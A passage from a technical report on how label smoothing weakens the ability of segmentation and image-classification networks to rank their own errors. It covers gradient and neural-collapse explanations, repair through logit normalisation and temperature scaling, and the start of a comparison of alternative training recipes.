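This supports smoothing as one cause of the weakness, but cannot show how much of it smoothing explains. Many modern training recipes combine smoothing with MixUp or similar techniques, and Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that MixUp can also harm error detection. The same uncertainty applies to ConvNeXt on Cityscapes, one of the newer networks that de Jorge and colleagues found worse than the ResNets at detecting errors in daytime scenes. Smoothing during its ImageNet training might have contributed, but so might several other differences.

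Galil and colleagues report that some of their best error detectors, which are vision transformers, were trained with label smoothing. If that is correct, smoothing does not always leave a network with a poor ranking. But Xia and colleagues checked the original papers and public code for these transformers and found no confirmation that label smoothing was used.

The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers often don't mention smoothing in their papers. Smoothing is so common on ImageNet that it sometimes appears only as a default setting in the training code. That code is therefore the place to check before relying on a downloaded network's uncertainty.

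## Why smoothing makes some errors look certain

Label smoothing treats every training pixel the same way, yet it changes how pixels rank. As the first section explained, a network that fitted its smoothed targets exactly would rank pixels as before, so Xia and colleagues look for the cause in data that the network fits badly.

Smoothed targets also make the ranking of pixels by confidence more sensitive to fitting errors. Suppose the predictions at two pixels are right with probabilities 0.999 and 0.99. The network outputs logits, so the relevant distance is between the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 6.9 and 4.6, or 2.3 apart. Smoothing at α = 0.2 changes the average training targets from 0.999 and 0.99 to 0.810 and 0.803, whose log-odds are only about 0.05 apart. An error of 0.1 in the logits could then put the two pixels in the wrong order.

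Less certain pixels lose much less of their separation. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the distance shrinks only from 0.81 to 0.67. An imperfect fit can therefore do the most damage among the most certain pixels, which are the ones a strict threshold accepts. This doesn't prove that a smoothed network will rank pixels worse, because its logit errors may also be smaller.

### The extra push on the largest logit

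Xia and colleagues explain the damage by comparing how the two losses change the logits during training. Since the target probabilities $q_i$ add up to 1, we can write the cross-entropy as

$$\ell = \log \sum_{i} e^{v_i} - \sum_{i} q_i v_i .$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit $v_k$ is $\pi_k - q_k$, the network's probability minus the target. A training step moves the logit against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the logit.

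Let $P_k$ be the probability that the annotated class is $k$ at pixels like this one. The average gradients are then

$$g_k^{\text{hard}} = \pi_k - P_k, \qquad g_k^{\text{smooth}} = \pi_k - (1-\alpha)P_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Subtracting the hard-label gradient from the smoothed one leaves $\alpha P_k - \alpha/K$. The largest logit belongs to the predicted class, for which $P_k$ is the chance that the prediction is right, or $1 - P_{\text{error}}$. Smoothing therefore adds

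$$\alpha(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

to the gradient on the largest logit. With 19 classes and α = 0.2, this is 0.18 if the chance of error is 5% and 0.07 if it is 60%. Smoothing pushes the largest logit down in both cases, but more than twice as hard where the prediction is probably right.

Suppose the network has an MSP of 0.95 both at pixels where the chance of error is 5% and at pixels where it is 60%. With hard labels, the average gradient on the largest logit is 0 at the first kind of pixel, where the confidence is already correct, and 0.55 at the second, so training lowers only the confidence that is too high. With smoothing, the gradients are 0.18 and 0.62, so training lowers both confidences, and the difference between the gradients shrinks from 0.55 to 0.44.

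The effect is stronger for a single annotated pixel, where the prediction is either right or wrong. The extra gradient is $0.2 - 0.0105 \approx 0.19$ for a right prediction and −0.01 for a wrong one. The table shows the full gradient on the road logit of the kerb pixel from the first section, for which the network predicts road with probability 0.85.

| Annotated class | Hard labels | α = 0.2 | Difference |
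|---|---|---|---|
| Road (prediction right) | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Sidewalk (prediction wrong) | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.01 |

If the pixel really is road, hard labels raise the road logit further, while smoothed labels lower it slightly. If the pixel is sidewalk, both losses lower the road logit by almost the same amount. Compared with hard labels, smoothing therefore reduces confidence in correct predictions but barely reduces it in wrong ones. It also corrects the error less strongly, because the upward push on the sidewalk logit falls from 0.89 to 0.70.

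These numbers describe one training step, so they are not enough to conclude that the final ranking must be worse. With the same gradients, a network that fit its targets perfectly would still preserve the order, because the targets do. The argument holds only if the network stops short of that fit and remains too confident in some of its errors. In that case, correct pixels, whose confidence smoothing has lowered, should no longer rank clearly above those errors.

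### Evidence from the largest logits

If this explanation is right, the uneven push should be visible in the logits of trained networks. Xia and colleagues looked for it by comparing right and wrong predictions with the same MSP. In the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with smoothing, the largest logit clearly tended to be higher for wrong predictions, but with hard labels there was little difference.

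Two pixels can have the same MSP but different largest logits because the MSP also depends on the other logits. In the following example, the 19 logits at each pixel add up to about zero.

| | Largest logit | Second-largest logit | Each of the other 17 | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 3.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.75 |
| Pixel B | 7.0 | 5.9 | −0.8 | 0.75 |

At pixel A, one class stands out and the rest are equal, which is the pattern that smoothed targets train the model to produce. At pixel B, two classes compete. A threshold on the MSP gives the same result for both pixels, though B looks more like a confusion between road and sidewalk. The largest logit can therefore contain information about errors that the MSP lacks.

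The trace was less obvious in the vision transformer and in DeepLabV3+, the network trained on Cityscapes. This fits the explanation poorly, because smoothing lowered the prediction rejection ratio more for DeepLabV3+ than for either ImageNet network. The uneven push may still occur in DeepLabV3+, but the logits alone are weaker evidence for it in segmentation than in image classification.

The previous section's results on sketches and customer tables are also consistent with the idea that the harm comes from badly fitted data. Networks trained on photographs fit sketches poorly. The tables are easy to fit, and they showed a weaker effect despite much stronger smoothing.

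### Splitting the smoothing loss

A second derivation starts from the loss itself. Subtracting the hard-label loss from the smoothed loss at one pixel leaves $\alpha(v_y - \bar v)$, where $v_y$ is the logit of the annotated class and $\bar v$ is the average of all $K$ logits. This difference has two parts:

$$\alpha(v_y - \bar v) = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{v_m < v_y}(v_y - v_m) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{v_m > v_y}(v_m - v_y)$$

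The left-hand sum covers the classes that rank below the annotated one. It acts as a regulariser, limiting confidence by penalising large gaps. The right-hand sum covers the classes that rank above the annotated one, so it is empty when the prediction is right. When the prediction is wrong, this sum amplifies the error, because its minus sign makes the loss fall as the wrong class moves further ahead.

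MaxSup, a modified form of smoothing, is based on this split. An ablation that trained an image classifier with each part separately gave these accuracies:

| Added to the hard-label loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.21% |
| Both parts (label smoothing) | 75.91% |
| Regularising part only | 75.98% |
| Error-amplifying part only | 73.63% |

The regularising part accounts for the whole gain in accuracy, and the amplifying part on its own makes the network less accurate than hard labels do. Keeping the amplifying part therefore seems to have no accuracy benefit. But the ablation measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much either part contributes to the poor ranking of errors.

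Both derivations describe the same extra term. The gradient of $\alpha(v_y - \bar v)$ with respect to the largest logit is $\alpha - \alpha/K$ if the prediction is right and $-\alpha/K$ if it is wrong, which are the 0.19 and −0.01 above. In both derivations, the problem comes from wrong predictions, which do not receive the penalty that smoothing places on right ones.

The name "error-amplifying" can overstate the effect of the amplifying part, though. At the kerb pixel annotated as sidewalk, this part pushes the road logit up by 0.01 and the sidewalk logit down by 0.01. The regularising part pushes the sidewalk logit down by 0.18, because 17 classes rank below it. The regularising part seems harmless, but it therefore causes most of the weakening of the correction. The amplifying part matters more when many classes outrank the annotated one.

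### Training pixels and unseen pixels

Both derivations concern the training data, but the errors that matter occur on new images, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. If a network labels every training pixel correctly, it gets the same extra push of 0.19 at every one, because there are no wrong pixels for smoothing to treat differently.

This is a realistic case because deep networks often classify nearly all their training examples correctly, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*. Smoothing still harmed error detection in all three of their networks on both CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over three runs, with hard labels before the arrow and smoothed labels after it.

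| Network | AURC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.95% → 2.59% | 90.1% → 81.4% | 84.9% → 82.4% |
| WideResNet | 0.48% → 1.72% | 93.1% → 83.6% | 88.5% → 86.8% |
| DenseNet | 0.57% → 2.03% | 93.1% → 82.8% | 86.2% → 85.5% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by less than half a percentage point for each network, so the change can't explain the higher AURC. The ranking worsened much more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, although CIFAR-10 is far easier to classify. The harm therefore doesn't simply grow with the difficulty of the data, even though the results on sketches and customer tables might suggest that it does.

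On CIFAR-10, smoothing reduces the separation between correct predictions and errors mostly among the more certain predictions. A threshold that accepts 95% of ResNet-110's correct predictions also accepts 43% of its errors with hard labels and 46% with smoothing. This increase is small compared with the drop of almost nine points in AUROC, so most of the lost separation must be at stricter thresholds. This fits the earlier calculation, in which smoothing moved the most certain targets closer together.

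We do not know how many training pixels the Cityscapes networks got wrong. Each training pixel appeared in an average of about 45 crops, so the networks had many chances to memorise it, but the annotations contain inconsistent outlines and mistakes, so a perfect fit seems unlikely. Anyone could find out by running the four published networks on the training images and counting the errors. If there are very few, the gradient argument needs another step to explain how the effect carries over to new images.

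### Tight clusters

That step might be explained by how smoothing arranges the network's features, the numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. The last layer has a template for each class, and a class's logit is high when the features match its template. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing draws the features of each training example close to the template of the correct class and keeps them equally far from the templates of the other classes. When they plotted three classes at a time, the examples formed tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. The triangle was less distinct with hard labels.

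Pixels whose features form a tight cluster all get similar confidence. If a new sidewalk pixel looks enough like road for its features to land in the road cluster, its logits and MSP will be almost the same as those of an ordinary road pixel. With hard labels, the road pixels are more spread out, so an odd-looking one is more likely to lie at the edge of the group, where the network is less certain.

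Wrong predictions do end up in such clusters. In their reply to reviewers, *Authors' response for paper "When Does Label Smoothing Help?"* (2019), Müller and colleagues added plots for an English-to-German translation network. The network predicted only about 80% of the words correctly even on its training data, and its errors also tended to form tight clusters. They also wrote that when an image classifier has near-perfect training accuracy, smoothing erases information that hard labels preserve.

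The same reply sorts the errors of a CIFAR-100 network by whether the true and predicted classes belong to the same group, such as fish. Over five runs, smoothing reduced confusions between groups from an average of 1,577 to 1,515. Confusions within groups barely changed, from 1,209 to 1,217. If this also holds for street scenes, smoothing would do little to prevent confusion between similar classes such as road and sidewalk. According to the reply, more experiments are needed before anyone relies on the pattern.

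This clustering is an example of neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge on their average late in training and the class averages move to equal distances from one another. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, trained image classifiers for 800 passes through the data and found that smoothing made the collapse faster and stronger. Smoothing encourages equal distances because its loss is lowest when all the wrong classes have the same probability, which hard labels don't require.

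Guo, Ross and colleagues followed misclassified test images during training on CIFAR-10 to see what collapse does to errors. The features of these images moved closer to the average features of the wrongly predicted class, and the network became more certain of its wrong predictions. After about 350 passes, the average loss on these images began to rise even though the loss over all test images was still falling.

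Their calibration results support the same conclusion. The table lists each network's ECE before and after temperature scaling, using α = 0.05 for label smoothing.

| Dataset | Hard labels, before | Hard labels, after | Smoothed, before | Smoothed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.13% | 1.41% | 3.78% | 1.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.89% | 5.56% | 6.73% | 6.52% |
| STL-10 | 10.51% | 1.30% | 12.51% | 2.12% |

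Smoothing improves calibration on two of the datasets before temperature scaling, but worsens it on all three afterward. Guo, Ross and colleagues attribute this to confident errors caused by the stronger collapse. That is plausible, since one temperature for the whole network can't lower confidence on those errors alone. But ECE is an indirect test of ranking, and they did not measure AURC or study segmentation.

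Collapse can improve accuracy even if it makes errors harder to detect. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, found that clusters spread out when a network memorises mislabelled examples. In their simplified mathematical model, this spreading helps explain why smoothing improves accuracy on new data. Some of the spread that allows low-confidence predictions in a network trained on hard labels may therefore come from memorised annotation mistakes.

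However, clustering alone does not necessarily damage the ranking. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses two-class linear classifiers, where smoothing gathers the training logits tightly around one finite value and the test logits more loosely around the same value.

Beck and colleagues prove that if the data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, smoothing moves the classifier towards Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical rule for separating two groups. For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spread, this rule also ranks the examples by their true chance of error, so smoothing could improve the ranking. The harm in deep networks must depend on something this model leaves out, most likely that deep networks learn their features as well as the final classifier.

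Varying the smoothing strength, α, is another way to test the clustering explanation. In the linear model, the classifier's ranking depends only on its direction, which changes abruptly with any smoothing and then stays nearly constant as α increases. Guo, Ross and colleagues likewise found similar degrees of collapse for α between 0.02 and 0.8. If clustering were the whole explanation, we would expect most of the damage at small α and little more after that.

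The Cityscapes results roughly match this, since the AURC rose steeply up to α = 0.2 and did not rise from 0.2 to 0.3. On ImageNet, about half of the ResNet-50's increase had occurred by α = 0.1, but the AURC kept rising at every step. The extra push on the largest logit is proportional to α, so it could account for the continued rise. Clustering and the uneven push may well both contribute, but no experiment has yet separated their effects.

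### Difficult examples and human disagreement

Zhu and colleagues argue that smoothing holds down the network's confidence on all examples and so erases information about which ones are hard. On CIFAR-10, the average confidence of correct predictions fell during training with smoothing, bringing it closer to that of wrong predictions. Their explanation agrees with the gradient argument about which predictions lose confidence, but it doesn't require any errors in the training data.

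A test of whether a model recognises hard examples needs a separate measure of difficulty, such as how much people disagree. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained a language model on the majority label, on smoothed versions of it, and on soft labels, which give the share of people who chose each answer.

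The table shows the correlation between the entropy of the model's output and the entropy of the human answers. It also shows the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the human shares, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (lower is better), for the third of the test pairs with the least disagreement and the third with the most.

| Training labels | Correlation with disagreement | Mismatch, clearest third | Mismatch, most disputed third |
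|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.487 | 0.158 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.1 | 0.487 | – | – |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.460 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.446 | 0.265 | 0.143 |
| Soft | 0.643 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Smoothing at α = 0.3 gave the same mismatch on clear and disputed pairs. At α = 0.5, it reduced the mismatch on disputed pairs but greatly increased it on clear ones. Smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every example, so the model cannot learn from it which examples are disputed. Only the soft labels improved the correlation. Kohli also found that 10 annotators per example gave 91% of the improvement in average mismatch but only 74% of the improvement in correlation, which leveled off between 20 and 50 annotators.

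Moderate smoothing hardly changed the correlation, whereas Xia and colleagues found that smoothing made error detection clearly worse on Cityscapes and ImageNet. Kohli considers these findings consistent, and they can be, because human disagreement is different from model error. If all 100 people agree on an answer and the model confidently gives another, the human and model entropies are both low. This counts as a success when measuring the correlation, but it is the worst possible case for error detection.

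A correlation over all examples is also barely affected by a few errors at the top of the ranking, where smoothing causes much of its harm. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the gradient argument. Computing risk-coverage curves for the same language models would be a more direct test, because it would use the models' own errors.

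## Repairing a smoothed model after training

Logit normalisation can restore most of the error-detection ability that a network loses through label smoothing, without retraining. It replaces the MSP with a different score computed from the same logits. Cattelan and Silva (2023) proposed it in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* as a general remedy for classifiers whose confidence scores separate errors from correct predictions poorly, and Xia and colleagues later explained why it suits smoothed networks in particular. On Cityscapes, it lowered the AURC of the network trained at α = 0.2 from 0.93% to 0.57%, close to the hard-label network's 0.49%.

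### The procedure

1. At each pixel, subtract the mean of the $K$ logits from every logit. This is called centring.
2. Compute the p-norm of the centred logits $\tilde v_k$, which is $\bigl(\sum_k |\tilde v_k|^p\bigr)^{1/p}$.
3. Divide the largest centred logit by this norm and use the result as the pixel's confidence:

$$s = \frac{\max_k \tilde v_k}{\bigl(\sum_k |\tilde v_k|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}$$

4. Do this for each whole number $p$ from 1 to 8 on labelled images kept out of training, and keep the $p$ with the lowest AURC.
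5. If the MSP has an equally low AURC on those images, keep the MSP.

Dividing all of a pixel's logits by the same positive number does not change which is largest, so the network's predictions stay the same. The score lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability, so a score of 0.74 does not mean 74% of such pixels are right.

Choosing $p$ takes little data. Cattelan and Silva needed fewer than 500 images to get close to the best result on ImageNet. Xia and colleagues used the 100 Cityscapes validation images they had set aside for tuning.

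The best $p$ on one dataset may be a poor choice on another. Across 84 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, a fixed $p$ of 5 worked almost as well on average as choosing $p$ for each network, while $p = 2$ gave less than a quarter of the benefit. But 2 was the best value for the smoothed Cityscapes network. A larger $p$ reduces the influence of small logits, which probably matters more with 1,000 classes than with 19.

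### Results on Cityscapes and photographs

Xia and colleagues applied the procedure, without the fallback to the MSP, to networks trained with hard labels and to networks trained with α = 0.2. The table gives the AURC, with the chosen $p$ in brackets.

| Network and data | Hard labels, MSP | Hard labels, normalised | Smoothed, MSP | Smoothed, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | 0.49% | 0.56% (4) | 0.93% | 0.57% (2) |
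| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 6.55% | 6.56% (8) | 7.62% | 6.22% (5) |
| ViT-S-16, ImageNet | 7.51% | 7.66% (7) | 7.93% | 7.20% (4) |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 6.23% | 6.16% (7) | 8.26% | 6.94% (4) |

On Cityscapes, normalisation recovers about four fifths of the error-detection performance lost to smoothing. It raises the smoothed network's prediction rejection ratio (PRR) from about 86% to 92%, compared with 94% for the hard-label network with the MSP. The hard-label network remains slightly better at error detection, though its mIoU is half a point lower.

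On ImageNet, the repaired networks are better than the hard-label ones at both classification and error detection. At a risk limit of 1%, the smoothed ResNet-50 can accept almost none of the photographs with the MSP, but 22.3% after normalisation. The hard-label network can accept 15.7%.

Normalisation makes little difference to the hard-label networks. The largest relative change is on Cityscapes, where their AURC rises from 0.49% to 0.56%. The fallback to the MSP should prevent this increase if the MSP also does better on the tuning images.

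Cattelan and Silva found that normalisation clearly benefited 58 of their 84 classifiers. The most extreme case was EfficientNet-V2-XL, which could not reach an error rate of 2% at any coverage with the MSP but reached it after normalisation while accepting 55% of the images. After normalisation, a classifier's performance at selective classification depended almost entirely on its accuracy, even for the accurate networks that had been surprisingly bad at rejecting their errors.

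Normalisation still helped when Cattelan and Silva chose $p$ for a ResNet-50 on clean photographs and then tested the model on artificially corrupted ones. At the second of five corruption levels, the model's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.9%. To get back to 80.8% among the accepted images, it could accept only 52.3% of images with the MSP, compared with 58.6% with normalisation. Xia and colleagues did not run a similar test on street scenes, so it is not known whether a $p$ chosen on daytime images also works at night.

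### Why it moves errors down the ranking

As the previous section described, a smoothed network's wrong predictions tend to have a higher largest logit than right predictions with the same MSP. Normalisation lowers the confidence in exactly these cases. Here are two pixels with three classes and centred logits:

| Centred logits | MSP | Norm ($p = 2$) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, −6 | 0.88 | 7.48 | 0.53 |
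| 2, −0.18, −1.82 | 0.88 | 2.71 | 0.74 |

The two pixels have the same MSP, but the normalised score ranks the one with the higher largest logit as less certain. In a smoothed network, that pixel is more likely to be misclassified. In a hard-label network, the largest logit adds little information about errors beyond the MSP, so normalisation has no benefit.

Xia and colleagues found that the difference between right and wrong predictions was less obvious overall for the smoothed DeepLabV3+, but it was still clear at high MSPs. A strict threshold accepts only predictions with high MSPs.

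Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that benefited were generally the less confident ones. They had expected the opposite, thinking that very large logits would mark inputs on which a network had become overconfident. They suspected that label smoothing and similar techniques were responsible but did not test this. Xia and colleagues consider this account incomplete, since low confidence on all predictions need not affect their order. An explanation also has to account for how right and wrong predictions differ.

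### What is left after centring

Xia and colleagues support their explanation by proving that adding the same positive number to every logit leaves the MSP unchanged but lowers the ratio of the largest logit to the p-norm, provided the logits are positive and not all equal. For example, adding 1 to the logits 4, 2 and 1 gives 5, 3 and 2, and with $p = 2$ the ratio falls from 0.87 to 0.81.

The proof rests on the fact that the added constant brings the logits closer together in relative terms. The second logit rises from 2/4 of the largest to 3/5, and the third from 1/4 to 2/5. Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by the largest logit gives

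$$\frac{v_{\max}}{\|v\|_p} = \Bigl(\sum_k (v_k / v_{\max})^p\Bigr)^{-1/p},$$

so the ratio must fall when these fractions rise.

However, centring removes any such constant. Both sets of logits in the example become 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33, so they get the same score. The proof therefore cannot explain why the centred score works. The mean logit of the smoothed ResNet-50 also averaged only about 0.003, so there was hardly any constant to remove.

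The useful information must lie in the shape of the logits, meaning the pattern of gaps between them. Centred logits depend only on the softmax probabilities, and the largest one is

$$\tilde v_{\max} = \log \pi_{\max} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log \pi_k .$$

For a given maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest logit is lowest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. It is higher when one or two rival classes take most of that probability and the rest get almost none, so a high largest logit is a sign of a strong rival class.

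Pixels A (one class above 18 equal ones) and B (two competing classes) from the previous section show this. They have the same MSP, but with $p = 2$ the normalised score is 0.97 for A and 0.72 for B. Entropy instead ranks B as more certain (0.61, against 1.28 for A). This may be why smoothing harmed entropy more than the MSP on ImageNet.

Xia and colleagues also checked the effect directly, grouping the smoothed ResNet-50's predictions by MSP. Within nearly every group, the normalised score fell as the largest logit rose. This supports the method better than the proof does, because it describes a real network's logits.

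A drawback of normalisation is that it discards the overall size of the logits. For example, dividing logits of 4, 2 and −6 by ten lowers the MSP to 0.46 but leaves the normalised score at 0.53. Discarding the size probably does less harm in smoothed networks, because label smoothing pulls the gaps between logits towards a fixed size during training.

With only two classes, the centred logits are always $a$ and $-a$, so confidence can differ between pixels only through the size of $a$. This method ignores that size and gives every pixel the same score, so it does not work for a network that only separates road from everything else.

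### Whether the constant should count

Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, argue that a method for correcting a segmentation network's probabilities should give the same result when a constant is added to all logits. Adding the constant doesn't change the prediction, so a correction that changes with it depends on something arbitrary. In segmentation, the constant can also vary from pixel to pixel within one image.

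Suppose road and sidewalk are the only two classes, and a correction multiplies the road logit by 1.2 and leaves the sidewalk logit unchanged. Before the correction, road and sidewalk logits of 2 and 0 give road a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10. The correction raises that probability to 0.92 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

A correction $g$ is translation invariant if $g(v + c) = g(v)$ for every constant $c$ added to all the logits $v$. Temperature scaling satisfies this condition. Matrix scaling, which replaces $v$ with $Wv + b$ for a fitted matrix $W$ and vector $b$, does so only if all rows of $W$ have the same sum.

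Kirscher and colleagues tested this on the averaged logits of five networks trained on Cityscapes. For each of three random splits, they fitted each correction on 50 validation images and evaluated it on 400 others. Dice is an accuracy measure similar to mIoU.

| Correction | ECE | Cross-entropy | Pixels relabelled | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 0.434 | – | 79.4% |
| Matrix scaling | 4.5% | 0.404 | 3.8% | 73.4% |
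| Matrix scaling with equal row sums | 3.4% | 0.328 | 2.4% | 72.8% |
| Matrix scaling of log-probabilities | 3.5% | 0.324 | 2.3% | 70.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.2% | 0.338 | 0% | 79.4% |

Both translation-invariant versions of matrix scaling were better calibrated than the ordinary version, but all three changed some predictions and lowered accuracy by six to nine points. Of the pixels that ordinary matrix scaling relabelled, half went from right to wrong and 30% from wrong to right. Temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, had the lowest ECE of the five methods.

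Kirscher and colleagues also report that the energy of the logits varies a lot within an image, and take this as a sign that the constants vary. This is weak evidence, because energy also depends on the differences between the logits. Pixels A and B both have a mean logit of about zero, but their energies are −4.1 and −7.3.

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit doesn't change the result of centred logit normalisation, because the mean, which is subtracted, also rises by $c$. Without centring, the result would change. Cattelan and Silva compared the two versions on their 84 classifiers and found almost the same average benefit, with a slight advantage for centring. A few networks whose mean logit was far from zero gained considerably from centring. The mean logit therefore seems not to help rank errors in these classifiers, and removing it is the safer choice.

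Kirscher and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy on Cityscapes, but not how well the corrected probabilities rank errors, so their table cannot show which correction would be best for rejecting pixels.

### Why one temperature is rarely enough

Temperature scaling is the more familiar repair, but it has limited power to reorder pixels. If $d_j$ is the gap between the largest logit and the logit of another class $j$, the MSP at temperature $T$ is

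$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}} .$$

When a single rival accounts for nearly all of the sum, the MSP depends only on the gap to that rival, and a pixel with a larger gap ranks as more certain at every temperature. Two pixels can swap places only if their gaps form different patterns, as they do at A and B:

| Pixel | $T = 2$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one class stands out) | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
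| B (two classes compete) | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

A low temperature moves B below A, as normalisation does, while a high temperature moves B above A. A temperature fitted for calibration may therefore be too high to improve the ranking. For example, overconfident hard-label networks need a temperature above 1 to calibrate them.

Choosing the temperature by AURC instead works much better. Cattelan and Silva compared both choices with logit normalisation. Here are their results for EfficientNet-V2-XL and for VGG16, an older network that already ranks its errors well, converted to PRR:

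| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56% | 81.6% |
| MSP, temperature fitted for calibration | 65% | 81.5% |
| MSP, temperature chosen by AURC | 80% | 81.6% |
| Normalised logits | 83% | 79.8% |

Over all 84 classifiers, the average gain in PRR was 3.7 points with a temperature fitted for calibration, 5.8 with one chosen by AURC and 6.9 with normalisation. These averages count a classifier as zero if it gained less than one point. A single temperature can therefore achieve most of normalisation's gain if it is chosen for ranking, but it needs more tuning data. With only 500 tuning images, its average gain fell to 5.2 points, while normalisation's fell only to 6.7.

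A low temperature and normalisation both work by reducing the influence of very unlikely classes. In the ordinary MSP of one ImageNet network, the classes ranked 100th and below together had about twice as much influence as the second-ranked class. Either method made the influence of these low-ranked classes negligible. Normalisation can also adapt to each pixel, because the norm acts like a separate temperature for each one. Local temperature scaling does this too, but it requires training an extra network.

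Nobody has published the same comparison for a smoothed network on Cityscapes. Testing a temperature takes little compute, so it makes sense to try values below 1 on the same held-out images used to test the values of $p$.

### Errors that stay certain

Xia and colleagues show rank maps of three Cityscapes scenes before and after normalisation. In the scene where both networks label part of the sidewalk as road, normalisation greatly lowers the smoothed network's confidence in the patch that was bright yellow on its map, but hardly changes the hard-label network's map.

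Normalisation helps less in the other two scenes. In one, it lowers the confidence of errors along object edges, but a group of errors at the lower right still ranks as certain.

The last scene has a mislabelled area at the lower left, near the road's median strip. Confidence stays high in much of that area after normalisation, whether or not the network was trained on smoothed labels. Normalisation does lower the smoothed network's confidence in its errors along the strip's right-hand border.

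Normalisation can lower an error's rank only if its logits differ in shape from those of correct pixels. If a wrong pixel has logits like those of pixel A, with one far above 18 equal ones, its score is still 0.97. At the lower left, the hard-label network is also confidently wrong, so undoing smoothing is unlikely to fix the error.

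## Choosing a training recipe when errors must be caught

Logit normalisation helps after a smoothed network has been trained. Someone who has yet to train a network can instead soften only some of the labels, penalise high confidence in another way, or vary the images and keep the labels hard. The papers proposing the five alternatives to uniform smoothing described below report accuracy and calibration, but not how well the network ranks its errors. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, is the only recipe here with such a measurement on Cityscapes.

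### Smoothing only near boundaries

In *Jaccard Metric Losses*, Wang, Ning and Blaschko (2023) smooth a pixel's label only if the $k \times k$ square around it contains a different label. They argue that boundaries are ambiguous and need stronger regularisation. A SegFormer-B3 trained on ADE20K, a set of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, labelled 82% of all pixels correctly but only 48% of those near boundaries.

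On PASCAL VOC, the best setting was $k = 3$ with α = 0.5, and larger squares needed weaker smoothing. A 3 × 3 square reaches only one pixel to either side of an outline. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, α = 0.5 would give the annotated class a target of 0.53 at those pixels and every other class 0.026.

The table gives their Cityscapes results, averaged over three runs, with hard labels before the arrow and boundary smoothing after it.

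| Network | mIoU | ECE, all pixels | ECE, boundary pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 78.7% → 78.7% | 0.76% → 0.97% | 16.1% → 11.6% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0.62% → 1.00% | 16.2% → 11.7% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-18 | 72.9% → 73.1% | 0.68% → 0.88% | 17.3% → 13.3% |
| DeepLabV3, MobileNetV2 | 72.2% → 72.5% | 0.69% → 0.96% | 17.6% → 13.1% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-18 | 72.6% → 72.4% | 0.68% → 0.97% | 17.5% → 13.6% |

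Boundary smoothing barely changes the mIoU. It improves calibration near outlines and slightly worsens it overall.

Making pixels along object outlines less certain could help or hurt error detection. Many errors lie there, so a threshold should catch more of them. But errors inside objects then rank as more certain relative to other pixels. Suppose 60% of pixels are more certain than a mislabelled patch of sidewalk. If boundary pixels making up 5% of the image become less certain than the patch, a threshold that rejects the patch keeps at most 55% of the image instead of 60%.

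Wang and colleagues designed boundary smoothing to go with a new loss that targets the intersection over union directly. If $x_i$ is the predicted probability of one class at pixel $i$ and $y_i$ is its target, the loss simplifies to

$$\frac{\sum_i |x_i - y_i|}{\sum_i \max(x_i, y_i)}.$$

This loss is zero only when every prediction equals its target, so it works with soft targets. The usual version undoes the smoothing, because for a single pixel with a target of 0.9, it is lowest at a prediction of 1.

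Combining the new loss with cross-entropy raised the ResNet-101 network's mIoU from 78.7% to 80.3%, a much larger gain than any smoothing in this report gave on Cityscapes. However, the ECE rose from 0.76% to 2.74%, and near boundaries it rose from 16.1% to 30.8%. Boundary smoothing lowered these to 2.09% and 21.2% and raised the mIoU to 80.7%. A poorly calibrated network can still rank its errors well, so these figures don't rule out the loss, but they are a reason to measure how well the network ranks its errors before adopting it.

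### Using the labels of neighbouring pixels

Uniform smoothing gives a kerb pixel the same small target for "train" as for "sidewalk". Islam and Glocker (2021), in *Spatially Varying Label Smoothing*, instead move probability only to classes that occur next to the pixel. They start from a 3 × 3 Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 1, replace the centre weight with the sum of the surrounding weights, and divide everything by that sum. In two dimensions, this gives

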